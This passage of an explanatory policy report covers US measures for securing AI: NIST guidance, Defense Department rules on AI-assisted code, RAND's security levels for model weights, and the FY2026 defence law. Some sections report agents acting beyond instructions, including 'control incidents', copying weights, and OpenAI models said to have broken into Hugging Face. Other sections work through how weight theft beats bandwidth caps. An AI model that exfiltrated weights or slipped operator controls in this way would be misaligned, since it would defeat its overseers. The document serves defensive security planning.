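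The draft and a January workshop drew more than 1,400 comments, according to NIST. Participants wanted worked examples and practical help, especially for small organisations, but they also asked NIST to avoid overly specific advice because the technology changes quickly. It is difficult to satisfy both requests in one document. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) also reports the concern about stability. NIST held three more online sessions in April and May 2026, and in the autumn its *Cyber AI Profile* page still listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments".

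### What the Department of Defense requires

NIST's information technology laboratory writes guidelines for federal systems that do not handle national security information, so the Department of Defense has to adapt the approach for itself. The department's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) does this for AI. As the title suggests, it works within existing departmental risk-management policy rather than setting up a new regime.

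*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction on software, made the guide's security requirements binding for some AI tools. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, approved the instruction on 31 August, and it took effect on 8 September. MeriTalk reports that teams developing proprietary software for the department may use only AI tools that the department has formally authorised and whose developers followed the guide's security requirements. Suppliers must guarantee in their contracts that they will not share government data or prompts, or use them to train models outside the department. They must also let designated officials audit how people use the tools.

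Developers may not enter non-public code, technical drawings or documentation into any generative AI service unless the service runs on the department's systems and is approved. For a software company with a defence contract, this could rule out the coding assistant its staff use for every other customer.

The rules for the code itself extend ordinary practice. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) quotes the instruction, which describes AI-generated code as "unverified input". This code goes through the same kinds of review and security testing as human-written code, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that matter for security or safety. Developers remain fully accountable for the result. But AI can produce code much faster than people can read it, so the department will need more reviewers or will have to accept a slower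 pace than the tools allow.

Software teams must also keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. If a coding model later turns out to have a hidden fault, the department can look up which programs were written with it. The clause applies to AI as a programming tool, so it would not by itself require the vehicle spotter's maker to say which pictures it used to train the model to recognise a tank.

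### Provenance, signatures and bills of materials

The department's record resembles a *software bill of materials*, a list of the components in a program. Such records are among the controls from older software practice that address the supply-chain risks Herpig discussed in 2020.

*Provenance* is the record of where something came from. For each training picture, the vehicle spotter's maker could record its source, the date, the person who labelled it and a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents. Under the common SHA-256 standard, the code is 256 bits long, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different code. Finding another file with the same code by trial and error would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, a 78-digit number.

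Hashes help against an attacker who buys a web address on a published list of training sources and replaces the picture there. If whoever compiled the list recorded a hash of the original picture, the trainer's software will detect the change and reject the replacement. The same check also rejects pictures that a website's owner has merely resized, so the trainer loses some good data, and it doesn't catch pictures that were already malicious when their hashes were recorded.

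A *digital signature* protects the finished model in a similar way:

1. The company calculates the hash of the weights file.
2. It signs the hash with a secret key that only the company holds.
3. The army calculates the hash of the file it received and uses the company's public key to check that the signature matches.

If an intruder swaps the file on its way to the army, the signature check will detect the change. But a valid signature shows only who released the file and that nobody has changed it since. If the training data was poisoned, the company will have signed a poisoned model, and the army's computer will accept it. The check also doesn't help if the intruder has stolen the signing key, so the key needs at least as much protection as the weights.

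Code.mil's *Play*, a guide for defence software teams, refers to a draft instruction that introduces an *AI bill of materials*, which adds AI models and training data to the list of software components. The guide also explains that the network where a product will run determines the rules for making it, so a team working on a low-security network must still meet a stricter network's requirements for anything it intends to deploy there.

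Such a list largely serves the same purpose as Comiter's map of shared components. If the vehicle spotter's engineers learn that the model they downloaded was tampered with, they can search their lists and find every product built on it. The list has to be detailed enough, though, because an entry such as "images from the web" would not help anyone trace a poisoned page.

Allied governments have recommended similar measures. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *AI Data Security* with the cyber agencies of Britain, Australia and New Zealand, which advises organisations to track where data came from, encrypt it, check its integrity with hashes and sign trusted versions. All of these are established ways to protect other kinds of data. The guidance also covers *data drift*, the gradual change in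 real-world inputs that makes a model less accurate even when nobody is attacking it. The vehicle spotter could become less accurate in this way if it were trained on summer pictures and then used in snow.

### Whether the old procedures hold up

Familiar controls help only if organisations can apply them. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and his colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The sample was small and the interviews predate today's chatbots, so the figure is no guide to current practice. But Siva Kumar later helped organise the 2022 workshop, and the finding helps explain why it emphasised training, shared tools and cooperation between security staff and machine-learning researchers.

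*Incident response*, the routine for detecting an attack, containing it and restoring service, is harder to extend to AI. Many security teams lack the knowledge of data science needed to recognise an attack on a model. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that, after a workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST concluded that response procedures designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. Participants warned that automated attacks and agent failures could unfold faster than people can react. They also noted that a system can do harm without a security breach, by giving a wrong answer or taking an unsafe action.

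NIST plans to update its existing guide, SP 800-61, instead of writing a new one. One part would deal with cybersecurity incidents that involve AI. A possible second part would deal with misuse, malfunction and other unintended behaviour, which would take the guide well beyond its original subject.

Much of existing cybersecurity practice still applies to AI agents. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these build on SP 800-61 and the Cybersecurity Framework. Network administrators would recognise the technical measures, which include least privilege, single-use machines, a short list of permitted network connections that all pass through a monitored gateway, and a quick way to shut an agent down. The organisation should also limit an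 agent's ability to copy model weights.

The less familiar assumption behind these measures is that organisations should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the controls frequently, which makes a program the company is running a possible intruder. The agencies use the term *control incident* when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. The system is the source of a control incident, rather than the target as in an ordinary cyber incident.

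The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused through prompt injection or a planted backdoor. Someone who finds that an agent has sent the vehicle spotter's weights to an outside server may not know at first whether an attacker caused it. Either way, the first steps are to cut the connection, stop the agent and save the logs. To find the cause, investigators will need a record of what the agent read before it acted, which an ordinary server log may not contain.

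## The case for protecting the most capable models against foreign states

Once a model's weights have been copied outside a company, the company cannot get them back by disconnecting a misbehaving agent or cancel them as it would a stolen password. Some security researchers therefore want far stronger protection for a few frontier models than for ordinary software. They worry most about intelligence services, which have more time, money and skill than the criminals most companies plan for.

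*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, makes the case for protecting the most capable models against foreign states. A thief who takes a model's weights avoids most of the cost of making it. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words.

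Weights are also easier to guard than an AI company's other secrets. An engineer can memorise a model's design, and much of the training data comes from public websites, but the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and few people need to read them directly.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. It included a route if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the route was new but likely, or if several vouched for cases that were not public. Many are mundane, such as unpatched software or a forgotten copy on a badly protected server. Others include a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, a spy who applies for a job, and an armed break-in.

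The experts then estimated how likely five classes of attacker were to succeed with each route against an average technology company. Eight routes were probably beyond amateurs, professional hackers and criminal syndicates, but within reach of states. A company that prepares only for criminals could leave all eight undefended. These estimates are rough averages of opinion, and the experts agreed much less about states than about weaker attackers. RAND suspects that its list understates the danger, because the most advanced operations seldom become public.

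### From SL1 to SL5

RAND turned the five classes of attacker into five security levels. Each level includes everything below it.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same trick on everyone | Reputable cloud hosting, a second login step, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, a log of every access, outside testing |
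| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few copies, narrow interfaces, two-person approval, background checks |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Physically separate storage, a hardware cap on outgoing data, encryption in use |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | A completely isolated network or purpose-built sealed devices, armed guards, nobody working alone |

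The same agency can mount an SL4 or an SL5 attack, depending on the priority it gives the target. RAND's SL4 attackers can carry out more than 100 SL4 operations a year, and the SL5 operations are the few that get the best people and tools. The number of independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail, rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

RAND offers the levels as a guide for security teams and does not say which models need which level. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND claims only that an SL5 system could "plausibly" stop most such attacks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since begun to turn SL5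 into detailed requirements.

### What each measure stops

Keeping fewer copies of a model's weights makes it less likely that one is left on a forgotten server. At Security Level 3 (SL3), RAND recommends storing the weights in a small number of centrally managed places and letting no more than 20 people make new copies.

Narrow interfaces protect the copies that remain. Even authorised staff would use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, for example by accepting a question and returning only the answer. Even a function that returns one weight at a time would be unsafe, because a program could copy the weights by calling it 100 billion times. RAND points out that popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings are incompatible with such an interface, since they give full access to the weights. Some of its experts wanted only a few dozen people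 to have any access, but others considered that unnecessary or unworkable.

Disk encryption no longer protects a model's weights once the chips load them for computation. *Confidential computing* addresses this by decrypting data only inside a sealed area of the hardware, which runs approved code and is closed to the rest of the machine. An intruder who has taken over the server's operating system should find only encrypted data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured the technique, though RAND judged it unready for production in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of the protection, and commercial designs do not address physical attacks. New security features take years to reach a chip, so developers have to request them long before they need them.

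Two-person approval stops a single bribed engineer, or a hacker with one stolen password, from changing the code that guards the weights. A hacker who controls two employees' laptops could still propose a change and approve it overnight. At SL4, RAND therefore adds a delay of at least 24 hours before such changes take effect, so that other people can notice and object.

Staff vetting makes it less likely that the two approvers are working together. From SL3 upwards, RAND would check every employee's background and screen those with access to the weights every six months. At SL4 it adds a programme comparable to the one for Americans who work with nuclear weapons. Thiergart and colleagues divide jobs into five tiers and have everyone fill in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's questionnaire for security clearances. People in the higher tiers must also report foreign contacts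 and give notice of travel, and those in the top tier accept restrictions that apply after they leave. The company repeats the screening of the top tier only every 13 months, but monitors its members intensively in between.

Vetting cannot prevent a foreign service from later threatening a trustworthy employee's family, so RAND's SL5 includes personal protection for people who handle sensitive material. Colleagues can also help by noticing warning signs. RAND cites a Department of Defense study of employees convicted of stealing information. In almost 40 percent of cases, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

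### How long a theft takes

A limit on outgoing data takes advantage of the size of the weights. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so the time to copy it over a network is:

- at 1 gigabit per second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours
- at 1 megabit per second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days

At the faster speed, a thief can finish between dinner and midnight. At the slower one, the security team has three months to notice.

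The thief may not need the whole terabyte, however. RAND warns that a model still works decently with only 4 bits per weight, which would shrink a copy of a 16-bit model to a quarter of its size. Many models also consist of partly separate components, and RAND thinks a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND's suggested SL4 cap (included in the table) limits the data that can leave in a year to 5 percent of the size of the weights, or 50 gigabytes for this model.

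| What the thief takes | 1 gigabit per second | 1 megabit per second | 50 gigabytes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, 1,000 gigabytes | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 20 years |
| 4-bit copy, 250 gigabytes | 33 minutes | 23 days | 5 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy, 62.5 gigabytes | 8 minutes | 6 days | 15 months |

RAND therefore advises developers to assume that a model's useful size is at most a tenth of its size in memory. The same caution applies to RAND's suggestion that up to 50 researchers could each take out one gigabyte a month. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to remove the full terabyte, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could remove the 62.5 gigabytes in under six weeks.

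RAND's experts argued heatedly over these limits because fifty gigabytes a year is too little for a popular public chatbot. It allows about 1,600 characters a second, which is enough for six users at a time if the chatbot writes 250 characters a second for each. Compressing the text would help, but not enough. RAND acknowledges that the right threshold needs more research.

The cap also does not stop someone from carrying out a disk, so it must be combined with searches and locked rooms. It protects small models poorly, and it does not prevent model extraction, which requires only the service's normal answers.

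Securing a model's weights does not protect know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the methods that make models better, which are spread across code, documents and people's heads. A spy can pick up some of them in a short conversation or by glancing at a screen. The report lists 44 ways to steal these methods and proposes a separate set of five security levels for protecting them. A foreign developer that learns a better training method still has to pay for the training, but it may get a comparable model without stealing the weights.

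### Specifying SL5

Thiergart and colleagues work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 whose technical members include engineers from AI developers and government security specialists. They plan defences against an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 experts over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. Like NIST's draft for predictive AI, their standard is an overlay on SP 800-53. The first version covers only measures that a developer must start years in advance, such as special buildings and chips.

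The developer would do its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the weights would sit in *weight enclaves*, each inside a single building. Only tested and signed code could run in an enclave, so a researcher could not just try out a few lines on the model. Hardware would limit how much data could leave the enclave, and larger transfers would require encrypted disks.

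The design suits developers whose models have begun to automate AI research. Such a model is valuable for its work inside the company, so the cap matters less than it would for a public chatbot. The model could write experiments in the enclave and send them out to run on other machines in the isolated network. But developers might no longer be able to train one model across several sites, because that normally requires fast links between them. Thiergart and colleagues suggest exchanging updates once a day on disks, but call the idea speculative.

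Screening incoming data is an unsolved problem. Every outside document or dataset would be quarantined until software had checked it for poisoning and other attacks, with a person reviewing doubtful cases. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available checks are inadequate against a sophisticated attacker. A state that could not steal the model's weights might therefore still be able to corrupt the model through the data it receives.

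RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), however, says companies can already use proven technologies to build highly secure sites that only run finished models. The two estimates are compatible because training is harder to secure, as it involves constantly changing code and far more traffic between machines. According to MATS, a research training programme, the task force is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers, so the full design has yet to be shown to work in practice.

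The cost estimates mostly concern staffing and slower work. RAND's SL4 calls for a security team of about 100 people and gives it a veto over product decisions that would weaken security. At SL5, the developer would leave a broken service offline rather than connect an outside device to repair it. RAND expects cost and effort to rise steeply with each level, and its experts disagreed most about the measures that would slow research.

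### What developers have in place, and what has leaked

Anthropic and OpenAI published policies in 2023 that promised stronger safeguards as their models became more capable. RAND observed in 2024 that such policies did not yet contain concrete security plans. By 2026, RAND estimated, without an audit, that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the lower-level measures for protecting know-how. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice falls short of SL5. It adds that, on the present course, developers will probably automate AI research before they reach that level.

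Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief for their help. This suggests that the two companies are interested, but a customer such as the Department of Defense cannot judge from this how well either one protects its weights today.

RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably a second. Meta's language model appeared online in March 2023, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak in January 2024. A spy service would be unlikely to publish a model it stole, so these cases are weak evidence about espionage. Their rarity is not very reassuring either, since RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them. Companies can also expose data by accident. In 2023, AI researchers at Microsoft mistakenly left 38 terabytes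 of confidential data open to outsiders, far more than a frontier model's weights would take up.

RAND's examples of model extraction come from research, and include Orca, a smaller model trained on GPT-4's written explanations. To catch hostile attempts, RAND would limit how fast each account can query a model. It would also look for patterns across accounts, because an attacker can spread the queries over many fake users. Most of its experts agreed that nobody really knows how well these attacks, or the defences against them, work.

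### Whether the effort is worthwhile

If rivals can build an equally good model within a year, the secret is worth keeping for only about a year. Supporters of strong protection can accept this, because a cap that stretches a theft to 15 months is enough if the model is out of date by then. They also expect leads to matter more once models speed up AI research, though this is a forecast. And a foreign army that builds an equally capable model still cannot study the exact one that an American headquarters relies on, as it could if it stole it. The objection is stronger against measures that slow the developer down, because a company could lose more of its lead to its own security rules than to spies.

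Open-weight models, which anyone can download, narrow the case further. RAND sees no point in guarding copies of a model once its developer has published it, and leaves such models out of its recommendations. SL5 would also be a waste of money for a developer if a thief could download a model just as good as the developer's own, though a weaker open model would not help the thief much. If an army trains an open model further on classified footage, as it might with the vehicle spotter, the new weights need protection even though the original ones do not.

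The advocates largely concede that companies cannot hold off the strongest states alone. RAND expects SL5 to require help from the national security community, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies may need help from their countries' intelligence and security agencies at the upper end of SL4 and at SL5. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national programme to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Some public work has begun. NIST's July 2026 workshop agenda included talks on the SL5 overlay and RAND's SL3 work, and *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes NIST's draft guide to securing AI data centres.

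Companies can do a good deal without government help. SL3 is meant to stop criminals and insiders, and SL4 would force a state to use one of its few top-priority operations to steal the model. Companies reach their limits soonest in vetting staff. Thiergart and colleagues can base their checks only on sources that a private employer may lawfully use, and they doubt that this is enough against a foreign intelligence service. They suggest involving the government through classified contracts, information sharing or a new law. Government help carries its own risk in some countries, and RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights where the intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets.

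## The case for light requirements and fast adoption

The worry that security measures slow research, which divided RAND's experts, also applies to military AI as a whole. Supporters of lighter rules think a rule can reduce security overall if it makes soldiers wait longer for useful systems, leads small and commercial firms to give up defence work, and is based on outdated technology. The leaders of the US Department of Defense have put this view most bluntly.

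### What the department asks of its suppliers

The Department of War issued three coordinated memoranda on 9 January 2026, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight. In one of them, the department's AI strategy memorandum (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells the armed forces that "speed wins". He wants them to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. A company whose product needs a six-month security review for every new version would struggle to win a contract, however safe the product is.

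Hegseth counts testing, certification and authorisations to operate (the formal approvals that let software run on military networks) among the possible "blockers". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements not set by statute. Officials who refuse a request for data from the CDAO, the department's AI office, must justify the refusal within seven days. Comiter, by contrast, wanted data sharing for critical systems allowed only by written exception.

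The main premise is that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not quite do what people intend. Hegseth gives no figures for either risk.

He also told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services within 180 days, so a company that wants to restrict military uses of its model risks losing the business. A presidential memorandum of 5 June goes further and, according to Mondaq, directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the administration's policies. Those policies include reliable and controllable AI, so a persistently careless supplier could in principle lose its contracts too. But the memorandum offers security help only to "willing" companies. That help includes shared threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises, staff vetting and better protection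 for data centres, much of which advocates of SL5 have asked for.

The department's other complaint is about paperwork. Hegseth told reporters that the department had been "impossible to deal with, a bad customer", according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Remobilizing the American Industrial Machine* (2026). On 14 September his deputy, Steve Feinberg, signed a memorandum titled "Fostering One Strong Industrial Base". MeriTalk's *DOD Moves to Shift Contractor Accounting to Commercial Standards* quotes Feinberg as saying that selling to the department should be "a line of business, not a corporate identity".

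Feinberg's memorandum lightens accounting, pricing and audit requirements for companies, and would let many of them keep their books by ordinary commercial rules. An independent accounting firm could certify a supplier's business systems in place of a government review. Holland & Knight points out that penalties for fraud and defective pricing remain, and that the memorandum does not amend DFARS. The contract clauses on cyber security therefore stand. The memorandum is relevant to security mostly for its general approach, which is to reserve the heaviest oversight for the work that needs it and to create no new compliance framework.

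### Voluntary rules for frontier developers

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), takes a similar approach to the companies that build frontier models. The director of the NSA uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones are "covered". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Developers that decline face no penalty, and the order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval. It sets no rules for how developers guard their weights. Federal agencies have firmer duties, including starting to strengthen the defences of their own systems within 30 days.

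The White House postponed the signing of an earlier version of the executive order, planned for 21 May, over concerns about American competitiveness. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the final text cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) cautions that the order is voluntary in form but sets up substantial government machinery for testing models before release.

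Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step, according to Fortune (2026), but their approval is weak evidence that the arrangement will work. Elon Musk argued in an interview quoted in Mint's *A rogue hack and China at the door* that officials without deep technical knowledge will find it hard to judge whether a model is fit for release, while competitors have both the knowledge and an incentive to keep a developer honest.

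On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company is to:

1. monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they do not break into other systems
2. give an internal team the job of checking those controls
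3. have an outside auditor or evaluator check them as well
4. put an independent committee of its board in charge of the whole arrangement

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that nobody can enforce it in court. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI. If xAI and SpaceX count as one company, only four of the eight companies in the May agreements for classified networks signed the accord. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. The terms also focus more on what a model might do than on preventing its theft.

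Some deadlines followed in December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before those standards exist. An accountant who certifies a defence supplier can use established accounting rules, but the accord names no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

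### Weighing a control against its delay

The case for light rules amounts to a comparison of expected losses. A control is worth having only if the harm it averts exceeds the benefit that people give up while they wait for it, plus the money it costs:

(p₀ − p₁) × L × T > B × d + C

Here p₀ is the yearly chance of a successful attack without the control, and p₁ is the chance with it. L is the loss from one attack, T is the number of years the control stays useful, B is the monthly benefit of the system, d is the delay in months, and C is the cost of the control.

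Take the vehicle spotter, with invented numbers. A security check lowers the yearly chance of a successful attack from 10 percent to 4 percent, and an attack would cost $20 million. The system will serve for three years and is worth $1 million a month to the army. The check takes three months and costs $500,000. In millions of dollars:

- harm averted: 0.06 × 20 × 3 = 3.6
- benefit forgone and money spent: 1 × 3 + 0.5 = 3.5

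The check is barely worth it. If the supplier replaces the model every six months and each version needs a new check, the harm averted per version falls to 0.06 × 20 × 0.5 = 0.6, while the army's loss from each check stays at 3.5, almost six times as much.

That is the best argument for speed, though it assumes the army has nothing to use in the meantime. If the old version keeps running during the check, the army forgoes only the improvement. If that improvement is worth $100,000 a month, the total cost is 0.1 × 3 + 0.5 = 0.8, still slightly more than 0.6. The result also depends on the type of control. A lock on the server room or a cap on outgoing data protects every later version, so its T stays long. Fast-changing models are a good reason to avoid lengthy checks of each version, but the building and the network still need protection.

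Delaying a defensive tool can itself weaken security. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) describes selected partners' first month testing Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds software flaws. Mozilla used it to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Each month of delay would have left those flaws open to anyone with a comparable tool. But Anthropic had restricted the model to about 50 partners at that point, so the episode supports giving defenders early access more than dropping controls.

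The formula also leaves out suppliers that stop selling to the army. If compliance costs $300,000 a year, that is 15 percent of revenue for a firm with $2 million in sales and 0.003 percent for one with $10 billion. When the small firm leaves, the army loses its product and relies more on the remaining suppliers, so a flaw in one of their models affects more of the army's work.

Federal News Network's *Three initiatives causing industry new concerns about DoD acquisition reforms* (2026) reports that, according to industry and acquisition experts, new compliance demands discourage firms from joining or staying in defence work. The experts were talking about an August memorandum on prices, under which the department wanted to pull cost data directly from suppliers' financial systems. Within four weeks, Feinberg's September memorandum called for procedures forbidding such automated access unless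 the contract expressly allows it, according to National Law Review's *DoW Signals Major Shift Away from CAS*. The episode makes the experts' complaint more credible, but it does not show how many firms leave because of security rules.

### The missing numbers

Compliance costs are the best documented part of the comparison. The other quantities have no reliable public estimates.

| Quantity | What is available | What is missing |
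|---|---|---|
| Chance of a successful attack | Laboratory results and a few recorded cases | How often attackers try and succeed against military models |
| Effect of a control | RAND's averages of expert opinion | Counts of attacks with and without the control |
| Loss from an attack | Estimates of what a frontier model cost to train | What an enemy gains by studying a stolen model or hiding a column |
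| Benefit of the system | The number of people who used GenAI.mil | What their use was worth |
| Delay | Targets, such as Hegseth's 30 days | How much of the wait security checks cause |

Hegseth's memorandum would fill only some of these gaps. He orders measures of deployment speed, use and effect on missions, and wants future funding to depend mainly on use and effect. The unclassified text includes no order for a matching count of attacks or losses. The department will therefore learn more about the benefits of fast deployment than about its harms, and each year's figures may seem to confirm that Hegseth was right. The US defence law of December 2025 has its own cost-benefit clause, and the same data will be missing when the department applies it.

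### Open weights and public scrutiny

Developers of open-weight models have a separate reason to oppose heavy rules. If anyone can download a model, thousands of outsiders can test it, and one of them may find a flaw long before the developer's own staff would. Rules that force developers to keep their weights private would exclude those testers. The argument comes from open-source software, whose code anyone can read.

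Public scrutiny works less well for models than for source code. A programmer who spots a mistake in source code can often correct it and publish a patch, but nobody can read billions of weights. Outsiders have to find flaws by testing, and a hidden trigger may never come up in a test. Attackers also get the weights, which makes evasion easier to calculate, and the developer cannot recall flawed copies. Even in ordinary code, public scrutiny misses many flaws. Firefox's code was open to everyone, but Mozilla still had 271 vulnerabilities to fix once it had a better tool. There seem to be no figures on how long similar flaws survive in open and closed models, which would allow a fair comparison.

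Open weights do have one clear advantage for an army, which can run its own tests on the model without the supplier's permission.

### What buyers cannot see

An army can measure how many lorries a closed model finds, but it cannot easily check how many copies of the weights the supplier keeps or whether a former employee's password still works. Suppose two firms offer equally accurate vehicle-detection models, and one charges more because it has spent $500,000 on security. A buyer that cannot verify the difference in security will choose the cheaper model, so the firm that spent the money has little reason to do so again.

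Critics can make the same point with the formula. A control that costs $500,000, causes no delay, and averts the same $3.6 million of expected harm is clearly worth buying for the supplier and the army together. But if $18 million of the $20 million loss would fall on the army, the supplier saves only 0.06 × 2 × 3 = $0.36 million, less than the control costs. A voluntary rule lets the supplier decide, so it would have a financial reason to leave the control out.

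Musk's answer, that competitors keep one another honest, works for faults that show up in a public product, but rivals cannot inspect a company's servers. In September, ten members of the House of Representatives from both parties wrote to their leaders about the OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face, an AI company. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* quotes their complaint that OpenAI had not known about the intrusion for roughly a week. They concluded that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting" of incidents.

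Lawmakers also object to how the administration makes its policy, calling its AI strategy "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). Many details of the voluntary process were still confidential in August, according to a reprint of *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*. Companies outside the talks cannot easily prepare for rules they have not seen. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House recently asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI standards centre to report to it informally, which raised doubts about the centre's independence.

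Some members of Congress want compulsory checks instead. In *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, Henrys describes a bipartisan bill from six House members that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. Senator Mark Warner proposed requiring developers to submit such models to the NSA for testing before release. Like the accord, the House bill would use outside auditors, but the Commerce Department would accredit them, and developers could not legally refuse an audit.

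## How the US defence law of December 2025 combines these views

Congress has already ordered compulsory security rules for one group of companies, the suppliers of the Department of Defense. Each year it passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) to set defence policy, and the act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512 covers how the department protects the AI it uses, and Section 1513 covers the security it must require from suppliers. The act includes something that supporters of each of the four approaches wanted, but some parts conflict, and Congress left the Secretary of Defense to reconcile them.

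### The department's own policy

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires the U.S. Secretary of Defense to develop and implement one department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The policy must address seven named threats, including tampered models, prompt injection, model extraction and supply-chain attacks. Two others are *data leakage*, the escape of private information (for instance in a chatbot's answers), and *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to break its own restrictions.

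The seventh threat is the *model serialization attack*. Serialisation turns a model into a file that people can store and send. Some file formats can hold program code as well as weights, and that code runs when somebody opens the file. An analyst who loads a doctored copy of the vehicle spotter could therefore infect the computer before the model processes any pictures.

Evasion and data poisoning are missing from the list, although Comiter based his case for AI-specific rules on them. The list is only a minimum, and a later clause on "corruption and unauthorized manipulation" probably covers poisoning. Evasion fits that clause less easily, because an enemy that paints a lorry to avoid recognition has altered only its own property.

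The Secretary must also apply security measures throughout a system's life, adopt "industry-recognized frameworks", set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, and train staff to spot weaknesses specific to AI. The frameworks requirement suits people who want to extend existing rules, and the others are close to what Comiter and NSCAI asked for. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) and WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* both wrongly list data poisoning under Section 1512. Congress named it only in Section 1513.

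Congress also wanted a review of how well the department's current practices work, with a report to the House and Senate Armed Services Committees by 31 August 2026. The report must identify gaps and any further powers or money the department needs, assess commercial security tools, and compare the department's policies with industry frameworks. It must also cover unauthorised AI software, such as a chatbot that staff use without permission, and models from "foreign countries of concern".

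### What Section 1513 covers

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) largely closes the gap that left the vehicle spotter's original weights outside the older rules. In it, the U.S. Congress defines a covered technology as an AI or machine-learning system that the department acquires, together with all the components involved in developing and deploying it. Congress lists source code, model weights, details of the methods, training data, and the software that tests whether the system is trustworthy. The test software belongs on the list because someone who alters it can make a faulty model pass. The list names no hardware, although "all associated components" may include chips. Other parts of the section cover physical security and counterfeit parts.

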